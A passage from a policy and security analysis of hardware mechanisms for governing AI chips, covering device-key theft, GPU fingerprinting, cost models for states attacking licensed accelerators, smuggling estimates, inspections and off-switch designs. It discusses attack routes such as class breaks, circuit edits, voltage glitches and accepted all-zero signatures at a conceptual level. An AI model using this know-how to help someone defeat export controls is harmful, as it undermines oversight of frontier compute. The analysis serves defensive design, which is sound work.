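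The operators of blockchain networks had to respond faster, because many had let anyone with a valid attestation join. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, points out that an attestation looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or a garage. Every network that published a response either already had additional admission controls or added them, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. These controls did not make the processors any less vulnerable, but a key stolen from an unknown server was no longer enough to join.

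Admission rules can't protect a network if every member holds the same key. On a network called Secret, all the validators (the computers that run the network) share one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

### Identifying GPUs by fingerprint

Another response to key theft is to stop using keys to identify chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Tee and Happel (2026) propose recognising each GPU by small differences left by manufacturing. (Happel works for TamperSec, the maker of protective enclosures.) Earlier work on GPU fingerprinting, *DRAWNAPART* (2022), used speed differences between the parts of a GPU to tell otherwise similar computers apart through a web browser.

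Tee and Happel make a GPU's processing units race to increment a shared counter. The units reach the counter in an order that differs from one GPU to the next, and the program records that order as the fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint on the same GPU.

Before selling a GPU, the maker would run the program with many secret seeds and record the results. Later, a trusted server would send the GPU one of these seeds, compare the answer with the record and time the reply. It would use each seed only once, so an owner couldn't replay an old answer.

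Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider, running the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They treated eight of every ten runs as the maker's record and tried to match the remaining two to the right GPU. A single run matched correctly 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100.

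Guessing would have been right about 4 per cent of the time, so the GPUs clearly differ. But the "up to 100 per cent" result comes from only 24 chips, and a fleet of 100,000 has far more chances for two chips to have similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per GPU at that scale. They also have not yet established that a fingerprint stays the same after transport, a restart or a change in temperature, and honest owners will fail the check if it drifts.

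Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a long time in a location check. An owner who made the program run 1 per cent faster, perhaps by raising the GPU's clock speed, would gain 29 milliseconds. In that time a signal can travel about 2,900 kilometres through optical fibre and back, and Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. The real GPU could therefore respond from the wrong country, without the owner having to imitate anything. Tee and Happel recognise this danger, which seems to be the most immediate obstacle.

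Anyone who copied the maker's records could answer for every GPU from an ordinary computer, which would be a class break. A registry of device keys doesn't have this weakness, because it contains only public keys. Making the records would also occupy each GPU for almost 12 hours, assuming a daily check for five years, which needs about 1,825 seeds, and eight runs per seed, as in the test.

Whether an owner could imitate a GPU's fingerprint is an open question. A program that predicted the GPU's answers accurately and quickly enough would work, without any need to copy the silicon. The owner can run the fingerprinting software on the real GPU about 30,000 times a day to collect examples. In 2010, a team led by Ulrich Rührmair showed that machine learning could predict the answers of several kinds of physically unclonable function, circuits that manufacturers had hoped to use as fingerprints.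 Those circuits were much simpler than a GPU, so the result may not carry over.

Tee and Happel accept that the method is secure only if such a prediction is impossible in the time allowed, and they call for repeated attempts to break it. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner could never be sure of having imitated them all. If imitation is possible, it could be cheaper than extracting keys. The prediction method would need to be developed only once, and each further GPU would need only some machine time to collect examples, with no laboratory and no risk to the chip.

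## What each kind of attack costs a state that needs tens of thousands of chips

The cost of an attack to a state that wants to train frontier models depends on how many chips the state needs, the price of each chip, and how many chips survive the attack.

### How many chips, and at what price

A cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, the example from O'Gara and colleagues, is no longer especially large. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and equates these chips with one to two cutting-edge AI supercomputers as of early 2026. By that comparison, one such supercomputer has as much computing power as roughly 225,000 to 450,000 of the smuggled chips.

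The estimate probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 looks similar but is in H100-equivalents, not chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations by the H100's. ChinaTalk's estimate is 378,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's total computing power.

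Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 in total. It reduced that total to account for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling affects the estimate most and has the weakest basis. Epoch AI guesses that investigators detect about 25 per cent of smuggled chips, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

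The second approach multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each sells. It follows an earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The two approaches gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates overlap, which is reassuring, but some of the same cases appear in both.

Customs records provide a separate check on the route through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 80,000 chips.

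Chip prices vary with the model and the number of middlemen. Epoch AI lists a broker called Mike, who handled 4,800 chips that the server maker sold for $180 million, or $37,500 each, and that were resold for $230 million, or about $48,000 each. Another broker, William, arranged an order for 2,400 chips at $50,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes 56 chips that reached Chinese institutions for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. It is therefore reasonable to assume a price of $40,000 per chip, though some of these sums probably include part of the server.

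### The cost of 50,000 working chips

The simple formula for an attack's cost, *F* + *N* × *m*, assumes that every chip survives. Physical attacks ruin some. If only a share *y* of the attacked chips still work afterwards (the yield), the state has to attack *N*/*y* chips to end up with *N*, and the difference is scrap. With *v* for the price of a chip, the formula becomes:

total cost = *F* + (*N*/*y*) × *m* + *N* × (1/*y* − 1) × *v*

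The first term is the one-time cost. The second is the cost of the work on every chip, including those that fail, and the third is the cost of replacing the failures. The formula leaves out the price of the *N* working chips because the state has to buy those in any case.

Suppose the state wants 50,000 working chips at $40,000 each, and each is about as fast as Nvidia's B200. By Epoch AI's figures, a B200 is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so the fleet would be equivalent to about 125,000 H100s. The table compares three attacks on this fleet. Every input is an assumption chosen for illustration.

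| | Costly per-device attack | Cheap per-device attack | Class break |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time cost, *F* | $20 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Marginal cost, *m* | $5,000 | $200 | near zero |
| Yield, *y* | 80% | 99% | near 100% |
| Chips attacked | 62,500 | about 50,500 | 50,000 |
| Work on the chips | $312.5 million | $10.1 million | near zero |
| Replacing ruined chips | $500 million | $20.2 million | near zero |
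| **Total** | **$832.5 million** | **$50.3 million** | **$50 million** |
| Total per working chip | $16,650 | about $1,000 | $1,000 |

The costly attack might be a circuit edit. Its marginal cost is several times the forum estimate of under $1,000, to allow for equipment, testing, and removing and refitting the cooling. The cheap attack might be an add-on board that a technician can install in a few minutes. This attack costs almost exactly as much as the class break, even though somebody has to work on every chip. Marginal cost and yield therefore matter more than whether an attack is a class break or a per-device attack.

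Ruined chips account for $500 million of the costly attack's $832.5 million. Halving the marginal cost to $2,500 would save the state about $156 million, but raising the yield from 80 to 90 per cent would save twice as much. At a yield of 50 per cent, the total would be $2.52 billion, more than the price of the fleet.

The reason is easier to see if the formula is written as *F* + *N* × ((*m* + *v*)/*y* − *v*). Dividing by the yield increases the price of the chip as well as the cost of the work, and the chip costs far more. When nearly all chips survive, each percentage point of yield lost adds about $400 per working chip, twice the cheap attack's marginal cost. Chips that fail within months of the attack also lower the yield.

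A smaller fleet changes the ranking. For 500 chips, the costly per-device attack comes to about $28 million, compared with $50 million for the class break. The two cost the same at about 1,850 chips. A laboratory that wants a few hundred chips may therefore reasonably choose the per-device attack, even though it would be a poor choice for a national programme.

Even the costly attack, which adds 42 per cent to the $2 billion price of the fleet, may not deter a state. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, so the buyer of a $25,000 chip already pays an extra $12,500 to $25,000. The attack's cost of $16,650 per chip is in the same range, though a state that smuggles governed chips would have to pay both the markup and the cost of the attack.

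### Time, secrecy and a search that may fail

If one workstation completes one chip a day, attacking 62,500 chips would occupy about 171 workstations every day for a year. The state would need around 285 technicians if each works 220 days a year. If every workstation needed its own $300,000 ion-beam machine, the machines would cost $51 million, or about $820 per attacked chip. The $820 is within the assumed marginal cost, but the $51 million exceeds the assumed one-time cost.

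The chips would become available gradually over the year, with an average delay of six months. If an accelerator is useful for five years, that delay uses up a tenth of its value, or $200 million across the fleet. To finish in a month, the state would need more than 2,000 workstations.

Once the state has a working exploit for a class break, it can unlock its whole fleet about as quickly as its technicians can load a file, rather than attacking each chip in turn. It can also start looking for an exploit long before it has 50,000 chips, since the search needs only a few samples. But it can't predict when it will find one, and it might spend $50 million without finding any.

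Suppose the state spends $50 million looking for a class break, succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise falls back on the costly per-device attack. Its expected cost in millions of dollars is 50 + (1 − *p*) × 832.5, or about $466 million with an even chance of success. If *p* is above 6 per cent, the search costs less on average than going straight to the costly per-device attack. If the cheap per-device attack is available, though, the search would have to be almost certain to succeed to save money on average.

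Making physical attacks more expensive also gives the state a stronger reason to look for a class break. Resistance to ion beams is still worth having, but the security of the firmware and signing keys needs to improve with it.

The calculation doesn't include how long the break will last. If the maker fixes the flaw in its next production run, the state has to pay to find another flaw before it can unlock newer chips.

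A class break is also easier to keep secret. A per-device operation with hundreds of technicians and a warehouse full of ruined accelerators is hard to hide from foreign intelligence, and any of the technicians might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A class break needs only a small team, though a single leaked file could reveal the flaw used to compromise the whole fleet.

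### Other ways to get the same computing power

A state will pay for an attack only if it has no better way to get the computing power. The most obvious alternative is to buy chips without a licence check. Most of the chips already smuggled into China have no such check.

Legal sales could supply many more chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved the export of 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. By July very few had arrived, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

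China's own policy is part of the obstacle, because Beijing discourages purchases of American chips to help Chinese manufacturers. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If that is right, China could obtain twelve times the 50,000 chips in the example by changing its policy, without defeating any governance mechanism.

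Older chips do less work, so a state would need about 125,000 H100s to match 50,000 B200-class chips. At an assumed $25,000 each, the H100s would cost $3.1 billion, plus extra electricity and floor space. The governed fleet would cost $2.83 billion with the costly attack and $2.05 billion with the class break. On these assumptions, older chips are only slightly more expensive than governed chips that need the costly attack, and they avoid the risk of a failed attack.

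The comparison will favour attacks more as new chips get faster and old ones wear out, but that will take years. CNAS estimated that developing secure hardware would take 18 months to four years and, as Ansari notes, allowed a further four years for governed chips to become sufficiently widespread. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, governed chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

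Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. American rules generally allow this, subject to restrictions on the customer and the use. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude rented chips. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, renting 50,000 accelerators would cost about $440 million for three months, roughly half the cost of the expensive attack, and $1.75 billion for a year. Renting suits a company with one large training run better than a military programme, because the provider knows who the customer is and can end the contract.

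Domestic accelerators avoid foreign controls altogether, but their supply has been limited. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while foreign suppliers legally delivered about a million Nvidia GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Those numbers are two years old, and Chinese chipmakers have had strong incentives to increase production since.

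Once an attack costs more than the cheapest of these alternatives, raising its cost further has no effect on a state that can get enough of that alternative. A governance mechanism therefore matters most when the state needs large numbers of the newest chips and can't rent them.

### Ansari's three tiers of adversary

Ansari argues that it is a mistake to ask whether a chip is simply "tamper-proof", because the answer depends on who is attacking it. The proposed classification has three tiers:

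- **Commercial actors** want to avoid licence fees or reporting. They mostly use software, for instance by altering weakly protected firmware, disguising a forbidden workload or exploiting a mistake in the licence check. Signed firmware and a properly enforced boot sequence can in principle stop them.
- **Well-resourced non-state groups** operate where the authorities leave them alone. They can measure a chip's power consumption to extract a key or disturb its voltage to corrupt a licence check, but they do this to selected chips, not on an industrial scale.
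- **States** have laboratories that can open chips, probe them, edit their circuits and reconstruct their designs.

The middle tier is a particular problem for Petrie's small licence-checking blocks. Each would have about 40,000 transistors, and Ansari thinks this leaves little room for glitch detectors and protection against power measurement, judging by how much space such defences take up in smartcards.

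Ansari considers it "economically implausible" for even a highly capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, and considers a supply-chain backdoor the more serious threat. The worked example supports the claim of implausibility only if the yield is very low. At a yield of 80 per cent, the costly attack would unlock 5,000 chips for about $101 million, which many governments could afford. At 20 per cent, unlocking 50,000 chips would ruin 200,000 others and cost about $9.3 billion in total. Ansari gives no estimate of yield, so the claim that physical attacks "do not scale" is plausible but unproven.

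A published class break also blurs the tiers, because a company can then use a flaw that only a state could have found.

Ansari thinks each tier needs a different standard of protection. For companies and non-state groups, breaking the mechanism should cost more than complying with the rules. For states, the aim should be tamper evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can't physically prevent a government from diverting nuclear material but tries to make sure inspectors would notice. A state that attacks its own chips might leave marks on the package, changes visible when an inspector cuts a sample open, or inconsistencies in a chip registry.

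This is a more achievable goal than making a chip that no state can break. It also makes better use of inspectors, who don't have to examine every chip. If a state has edited one chip in ten, cutting open 30 at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one edited chip, since the chance that all 30 are unedited is 0.9<sup>30</sup>. With the costly attack, the state would also have to explain 12,500 ruined chips.

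### Attacks that leave no physical trace

Tamper evidence is much less effective against class breaks. An owner who loads firmware through a boot ROM flaw doesn't scratch the package or cut any wires. After a restart with the original firmware, the chip may be indistinguishable from an untouched one. If the break uses a stolen signing key, even the firmware's signature is genuine. The attacker may have had to cut open a few chips to find the flaw, but can keep those in a laboratory that inspectors don't know about.

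Inspectors can detect false location reports by looking for the chips themselves. A server may accept a forged reply that places a chip in Malaysia, but inspectors who visit the site won't find the chip there. If a tenth of a registered fleet is missing, the same sampling calculation gives inspectors a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip when they check 30 at random, however the owner defeated the location check.

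Inspectors have to be sure that the chip in the rack is the registered one, and smugglers have already used substitutes to deceive them. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited a report that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that the accused in the case against employees of the server maker Super Micro allegedly used dummy servers and removed labels with a hairdryer. It adds that companies often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have an interest in further sales, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

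An inspector could defeat these tricks by disconnecting a server from the network and having each chip sign a new random number and complete a demanding calculation. A relabelled or empty server would fail this test. If the owner had put extracted device keys into cheaper machines, those machines could produce the signatures but would have difficulty completing the calculation.

How much notice an owner gets before an audit matters as much as how the audit is done. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that this does not require random or short-notice visits, so an owner may have time to prepare. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the copied serial numbers support the objection. That version would also require reports to the Commerce Department when there is evidence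 of tampering, including attempts to "spoof" a mechanism, but a class break that leaves no evidence would not have to be reported.

Physical inspections look like poor value when ping-based location checks work. Researchers at CSET judged five ways of verifying location by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them, according to Tavenner. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement. A class break in the ping-based check would reverse the ranking, because an owner who could forge every reply would stop the check from finding diverted chips, however much the state spends on it.

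R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that location verification would create new shared targets. The chips would need a modified trusted execution environment that can communicate over the network, and between 39 and 500 landmark servers would have to be reachable from all over the world. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, doesn't identify a specific flaw. One of its examples, an attacker who delays network signals, is weaker than it sounds, because delays can cause false alarms but can't hide smuggling. An attacker who took over the landmark servers could do much more, and a physical inspection would be one of the few ways to discover it.

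Licence checks and workload attestation are harder to back up with inspections, because an owner who has defeated them doesn't need to move the chips. An inspector would still find every chip in the right rack with the right serial number. The inspector could give a chip an expired licence and see whether it stops, but the owner may have restored the original firmware before the inspection.

The evidence then has to come from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for agreements that cover thousands of chips. Only one relies on security features in the chips. Two use external devices, one with taps that record the traffic between chips and the other with sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If a data centre declares its chips idle but draws enough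 electricity to run them all, a power meter can reveal the discrepancy even when the chips' boot ROM has a flaw.

The paper claims that each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented, but this is a goal for future research. It predicts that owners will be able to get round the hardware layers until there is substantial progress on a long list of technical problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, so an authority that suffered a class break now would mostly depend on these human sources.

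These responses also require access to the chips. The IAEA inspects only countries that have agreed to inspections. If chips are smuggled from Malaysia into a country that admits no inspectors, the authority can learn that they are missing but can't examine them. Only a mechanism that stops the chips from working would still constrain their owner.

### Whether AI makes flaws cheaper to find

AI tools that search code for security flaws could lower the one-time cost of an attack, which would reduce the total cost of class breaks most. If AI reduced every *F* in the table by 90 per cent, the cost of the class break would fall from $50 million to $5 million. The costly per-device attack would fall only from $832.5 million to $814.5 million, because nearly all of that money goes on work on individual chips and replacements for ruined ones.

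A state that can afford $50 million may care more about its chance of success than about the cost. In the earlier calculation, a search with a 5 per cent chance of finding a class break was not quite worth its cost. If AI raised that chance to 50 per cent, the search would almost halve the expected cost.

No published result from 2026 seems to measure how much AI lowers the cost of breaking an accelerator's boot ROM or licence check. The closest evidence in Ansari concerns small microcontrollers. Automated tools found flaws in their protected enclaves without human help, but people had already found the same flaws by hand. The tools also used symbolic analysis, which works through a program's possible paths mathematically, so the result is weak evidence about current AI models.

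There is better evidence for ordinary software. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems had to find and repair flaws planted in widely used programs. The finalists found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. This suggests that the same tools help both attackers and defenders. The results are less useful as a measure of what AI systems can do now, because the systems have improved a good deal since then.

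Hardware slows an attacker down in ways that software doesn't. If the boot ROM's code isn't public, the attacker first has to extract it from a chip. Some flaws appear only when the circuit misbehaves, and finding them takes measurements on physical chips. AI might have helped Plin interpret the infrared photographs of the RP2350, but the camera would still have needed 55 hours to take them. A firmware flaw, or a mistake in how a chip parses a licence, is much closer to the problems AI tools already handle.

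Before a chip goes into production, AI should help its maker at least as much as it helps an attacker. The maker has the source code and the circuit design, can run the same tools on both, and can fix any flaws they find. But the maker has to check every component, while an attacker needs only one flaw that the maker missed.

After production, the advantage moves to the attacker, because the boot ROM can't change but the tools for finding flaws in it keep improving. If a maker finalises a design in 2027, an owner who still has the chip in 2032 can search it with tools that include five years of improvements the maker didn't have. The maker can also use the newer tools to find and patch flaws in ordinary firmware, but a patch helps only if the owner has to install it.

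## Design choices that confine a break to one chip

A chip designer can't rule out every attack but can limit how many chips one successful attack compromises. Most ways of doing this move the weakness elsewhere. For example, if a chip holds no secrets, it depends on secrets held by an office.

### A separate key for every chip

If every chip has its own device key, an attacker who extracts one key can't use it for the rest of the fleet, as long as the verifier counts identities. The designer still has to decide how each chip gets its key and where to store it.

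A chip can generate its key once with an on-chip random number generator and burn it into fuses. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, objects that attackers can read fuses by imaging them, as the RP2350 team later did. Bellemare prefers a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives the key from many tiny manufacturing differences, such as slight variations in how transistors of the same design respond to the same voltage. The chip recreates the key each time it powers up, so it stores no key while switched off. Heat and voltage affect the measurements, so the chip also needs error-correcting circuits.

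Machine learning attacks have repeatedly broken "strong" PUFs, which can answer a huge number of challenges. "Weak" PUFs produce only one or a few keys, so an attacker has too few examples to learn from. Manufacturers already use weak PUFs widely, especially in small connected devices.

With a PUF or an on-chip generator, the factory never has to know a chip's private key. It records only the public key, so a thief who copies the factory's list can't use it to impersonate any chip. If the factory generates the private keys and loads them into the chips, the same theft is a class break, because the thief can impersonate every chip on the list.

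An attacker may still be able to extract a key that a PUF protects. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the key passes through wires and registers whenever the chip uses it, and that an attacker might probe them at that moment. They suggest a layout in which nobody can reach those wires without destroying the PUF. With or without this layout, the attacker must repeat the work on each chip. But unique keys don't protect against a firmware flaw that makes every chip sign false statements with its own genuine key.

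### Signing keys that one thief can't use alone

A licence check that uses only a public key leaves no secret on the chip. It also takes little circuitry, since a compact circuit for checking signatures needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates. The authority's signing key still needs protecting, because it can sign licences for every chip.

Authorities normally keep such keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that make signatures without releasing the key. They can also divide the power to sign by having the chip store *n* public keys and accept a licence only if it carries valid signatures for at least *k* of them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators as a possible requirement.

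Suppose each of three regulators has an independent 5 per cent chance of having its key stolen, and a 5 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when a licence is due.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can issue licences | Chance that the regulators can't |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator, acting alone | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | about 0.01% | 14% |

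Requiring all three keys makes theft very unlikely to succeed, but it also lets any one regulator shut down every chip. The low percentages hold only if each key's risk of theft is independent of the others. If all three regulators buy the same model of security module, a flaw in that model could expose all three keys.

Splitting one key doesn't protect the others. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulators' public keys are part of the firmware, which the chip's maker signs alone. Anyone with the maker's key could therefore sign firmware that trusts a different regulator or skips the licence check. The split adds little protection unless the maker's key is split too.

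Petrie's later design, the embedded off-switch, builds the licensing authority's public key into the circuit itself, so nobody can replace it through a firmware update. Because the authority can't change the key either, anyone who stole the matching private key could issue licences for those chips as long as they lasted.

To limit the damage from a break, Petrie proposes a different licensing key for each batch of chips. Hardwiring the key complicates this, because each batch would need a slightly different circuit and therefore at least one different mask (the stencil that prints a layer of the chip). Alternatively, every chip could contain all the public keys and use a fuse to select one, but attackers could then try to alter the selection.

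Batch keys also need separate storage. Suppose an authority keeps 20 batch keys in 20 vaults, each with a 1 per cent chance of a theft. The chance that at least one key is stolen is 18 per cent, but each key unlocks only 5 per cent of the chips. If all 20 keys are in one vault, the chance of a theft is only 1 per cent, but the thief can unlock every chip. The average loss is the same in both cases, as in Schneier's comparison of burglaries and floods.

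The authority has to keep backups of its licensing keys, because losing one would permanently disable the chips that depend on it. Petrie recommends storing encrypted copies in several places, though each copy gives a thief another target.

### A small root of trust that outsiders can inspect

The boot ROM flaw in the Tegra X1 came from a missing limit on the size of incoming data. A smaller root of trust has fewer places for such mistakes, and publishing its design lets more people look for them.

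OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a hardware root of trust, and Caliptra is meant for use inside data-centre chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider both promising, as well as seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers have mathematically proved important properties of its code. They argue that commercial chipmakers rush to release products and that customers are poorly equipped to judge how secure those products are. A patient, open process could do better, though such projects usually have little money.

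Formal verification proves that a design matches its written specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. It could rule out the Tegra flaw if the specification included the size limit. It can't detect a mistake in the specification, and it assumes that the circuit behaves as designed, which fault injection prevents. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia already seems to have formally verified the security logic on the small processors inside its GPUs.

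A factory could also produce chips that depart from a good design. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one. With 5,000, the chance would be 99 per cent. The chance of detecting an altered chip is lower, because testers would put only some of the sample through the most detailed imaging.

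They also propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that a smuggler can't easily collect a batch known to be compromised.

Reviewers can miss a weakness that an expert has hidden. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, including Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator that Juniper used in its firewalls. They recommend that countries with reason to distrust each other justify every design choice to one another.

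If several makers adopted the same open design for a root of trust, a flaw that survived the review could compromise all of their chips at once, whereas a flaw in a proprietary design affects one maker's chips.

### Updates that an owner can't refuse

Petrie's 2024 design would add offline licensing to existing AI chips through a firmware update. Each licence allows a set number of clock cycles, 10<sup>15</sup> in Petrie's example, or roughly six days of continuous work at an H100's top speed. Licences are also numbered, and the chip accepts only a licence with a higher number than any it has used before.

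To prevent a licence from being reused, the chip could record each one in spare fuses, but Petrie guesses that the chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If it had 100 and used one for each licence, it could accept a new licence only every 18 days over a five-year life. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new random number each time and accept only a licence that included it.

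The design is attractive because it could be deployed quickly. Petrie estimated that, without new silicon, a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment perhaps a year. Nvidia's product documents imply that the H100 has the necessary features. However, the design is still open to physical attacks, and an owner could keep running a signed release after a flaw was found in it.

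*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to force updates. Every licence would state the oldest acceptable firmware version. A chip with older firmware would stop working until its owner updated it, and a chip that never received a new licence would stop when its current one ran out. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore an update for three months at most.

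Expiring licences can force an owner to update a chip's firmware only if the old firmware enforces them. Suppose version 5 has a flaw in the code that reads licences. When the licence expires, the chip stops computing, but it still has to run version 5 to read the next licence. An owner who can exploit the flaw at that point never has to install version 6. Expiring licences are more useful against flaws that the owner can reach only while the chip is working normally, such as a flaw in the code that counts a training run's operations.

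Owners can also save licences for later, because a meter that counts cycles doesn't advance while the chip is idle. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

Forced updates also carry a political risk, since governments could use them to impose ever stricter rules. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest letting every chip return to a permanently approved version with only basic rules, such as a limit on cluster size. But chips would have to accept this version even after someone found a flaw in it. The fallback would need to be exceptionally simple and well tested, because it would in effect be as permanent as a boot ROM.

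### The embedded off-switch

Petrie's 2025 design builds the licence check into thousands of "security blocks" in the accelerator's circuits. Each block controls a small but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right at a junction, and performs it only while the block has a positive allowance.

When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the owner sends the nonces to the authority. The authority signs a licence for each nonce. The block checks the signature against its hardwired public key and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops at zero.

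The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice. Even if a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block used two licences a day for five years, the chance that a new nonce matched an earlier one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

The blocks need very little room:

- The signature checker has about 9,000 gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors at four per gate.
- The random number generator can need as few as 70 transistors.
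- A whole block therefore fits within about 40,000 transistors.
- Ten thousand blocks need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

Chip designers also have to fit the blocks in without slowing the surrounding circuits, and a faulty block could stop a paying customer's chip from working. Each renewal requires sending the nonces out of the facility. At 16 bytes each, 1,000 blocks would produce 16 kilobytes of outgoing data per renewal, which could worry operators who keep their machines off all networks to prevent leaks.

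Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a secret private project with $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a state is a more ambitious goal. The costly per-device attack in the earlier example would unlock 50,000 chips for less than $1 billion, so even this private project could afford a similar attack if one edit per chip were enough.

### What thousands of blocks add

Suppose an attacker has to defeat 1,000 blocks on a chip and succeeds with each one 99 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating all of them is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.004 per cent. About one chip in 23,000 would be fully unlocked, compared with 99 in 100 if each chip had a single block.

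This calculation assumes that one surviving block makes the chip useless. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get past every block, but in another that disabling a majority would be enough. If the attack has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding on each block, about 10 of the 1,000 blocks would survive on average, and the attacker would almost certainly defeat a majority. If the chip could work with up to 20 blocks still locked, the attack would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

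Accelerators tolerate some faulty parts. Nvidia sells the main server version of the H100 with 132 of its 144 processor groups switched on, which lets it use chips with defects. If each of the 10 surviving blocks disabled a different group, the owner would lose about 8 per cent of the chip's computing power and could adapt the software to avoid the disabled groups. A block on a route that all the groups share would be much harder to avoid. Petrie recommends checking the physical layout to make sure several blocks control every path through the chip.

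The attacker's chances also depend on whether a failed attempt can be repeated. A failed ion-beam edit may ruin the chip, but a failed voltage glitch may do no harm. If the attacker can retry once on each block that survives the first attempt, the success rate per block rises to 99.99 per cent and the chance of defeating all 1,000 rises to about 90 per cent. Petrie's defences include glitch detectors that reset the allowance, and random timing so that one pulse doesn't catch every block at the same stage. Because the allowances return to zero at power-on, the attacker would also have to repeat the glitches after every shutdown.

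### When every block fails together

The assumption of independence fails completely if the blocks share a flaw. In 2022 a researcher found that recent versions of Java accepted an ECDSA signature made up entirely of zeros as valid for any message. Petrie's blocks would use the same type of signature. If their circuits contained the same mistake, every block on every chip would accept a licence with an all-zero signature, and no update could correct the flaw. A stolen licensing key would have the same effect.

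If the chance of such a common-mode failure is *c*, the total chance of defeating a chip with 1,000 blocks is roughly *c* + 0.004 per cent. When *c* is 1 per cent, the total is about 1 per cent, and adding another 9,000 blocks makes practically no difference.

The random number generators might also fail together. The owner controls the voltage and temperature of the whole chip, so a disturbance that made one generator predictable could affect thousands of others. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness in each block.

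The broader answer is to mix different kinds of block on the same chip:

- **No random numbers.** The block makes each nonce from its own identity and a counter in antifuses. Daily licences over five years would use about 2,000 bits. The counter needs a high-voltage supply from outside the block, which an attacker might disable.
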